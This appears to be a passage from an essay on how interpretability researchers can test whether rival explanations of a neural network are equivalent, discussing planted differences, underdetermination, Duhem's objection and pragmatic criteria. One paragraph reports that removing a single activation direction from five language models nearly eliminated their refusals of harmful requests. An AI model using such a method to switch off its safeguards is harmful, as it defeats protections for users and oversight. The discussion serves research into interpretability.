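Planted differences may be easier to find than natural ones, because human-written programs tend to have clear steps, while a trained network may spread the same steps over many components. Sun and Toneva reduce this problem by training their networks instead of using the compiler's output directly.

A researcher can also keep the real network and change a single gate or condition in one of the explanations, so that the altered version disagrees with the original on a known fraction of tests. This takes less work because it requires no new networks. If the search misses this difference, its failure to separate the original rivals isn't good evidence that they are equivalent. The study of language-model designs included a similar control, a design known to differ from the others, and the measurements detected that difference.

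Once a search's ability to find differences has been measured, the final claim can be specific. It might read: "A and B made the same prediction on 3,000 random single-site swaps between prompts from this template, so they differ on less than 0.1% of such swaps at 95% confidence. A gradient search also found no difference, though it found 46 of 50 planted differences that affected one swap in 100,000." *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends this kind of wording, which names the set of explanations that the evidence can't separate and limits the scope of the claim. It argues that a narrower claim contributes more than one that overstates its evidence.

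### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science disagree about whether there is still a fact about which of two explanations is right when both have passed every test anyone can devise.

Méloux and colleagues compare this situation to classical mechanics. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities and finds its path by applying a condition to the whole trajectory. The Hamiltonian formulation uses positions and momenta and describes how the system changes from one instant to the next. The two posit different underlying quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence fits two rivals equally well.

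One can object that the two formulations are not rivals. For ordinary mechanical systems, a standard formula converts either one into the other, so they look like the same description under different names. Anyone who accepts this will see no reason to keep arguing, but those who think the formulations make different claims about the world will take the example to show that evidence can't always decide between rival explanations.

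For neural networks, the comparison with physics is probably too pessimistic. An experimenter can record or change any step of a network's computation, and most rival explanations in this field have so far been shown to agree only on a short list of tests. Underdetermination is still a problem because there are too many inputs and joint interventions to test them all, but it is harder to establish that it is permanent than it is in physics.

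#### Duhem's objection

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, and when it fails, logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to give up. In interpretability, the auxiliary assumptions include the alignment, the replacement values for ablated components, and the measure of success.

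Shi and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the indirect-object and greater-than circuits. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they used replacement values from altered inputs, but not when they used zeros. A defender of the circuits could cite the first result as evidence of their importance, and a critic could dismiss it as an artefact of the replacement values.

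Duhem's point also applies to failed searches. Two explanations may agree on every test because both rely on the same mistaken assumption, and a certificate can be wrong for the same reason. The usual reply is that researchers can test auxiliary assumptions separately, for example by repeating the experiment with other replacement values. They can also commit to those assumptions in advance, so that nobody can choose which one to blame after seeing the result. These steps don't refute Duhem, but they make it much harder to explain away a result.

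#### Are prediction and control enough?

In the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues describe, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network for some stated purpose. If two explanations do this equally well, pragmatists see no need to decide which is true.

Prediction alone would be too weak a standard. He and colleagues studied five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. After they removed a single direction from each model's activations, none refused more than 1.4% of those requests. An explanation could predict every ordinary refusal and still be useless to someone who wants to know how easily an attacker could switch refusals off. Pragmatists can accept this because they require control as well as prediction, but their standard then has to include interventions.

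A harder objection is that purposes change. Two explanations that serve equally well today may lead to different decisions after further training, or when an auditor looks for behaviour that the original tests never covered. The pragmatist can answer that a new purpose calls for a wider class of tests. That seems right, and it turns pragmatic equivalence into the claim about a stated class of interventions, where the purpose determines the class. This is enough for most engineering work, but it is less satisfying for an auditor, who often can't say in advance which situations will matter.

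Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, defend truth as the aim. They begin with two published explanations of the same model on an algorithmic task, both apparently valid and yet inconsistent with each other. To choose in such cases, they recommend properties that they regard as signs of truth. The most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that played no part in forming the explanation), and being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

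$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

These criteria are useful while two explanations still make different predictions. If their predictions are the same, they give the same probability to old and new data, so they tie on accuracy and fruitfulness, and only complexity can separate them in the formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways of measuring simplicity and note that different measures may rank explanations differently. Simplicity may be a sensible way to choose a working explanation, but it is a poor substitute for a test that separates the two.
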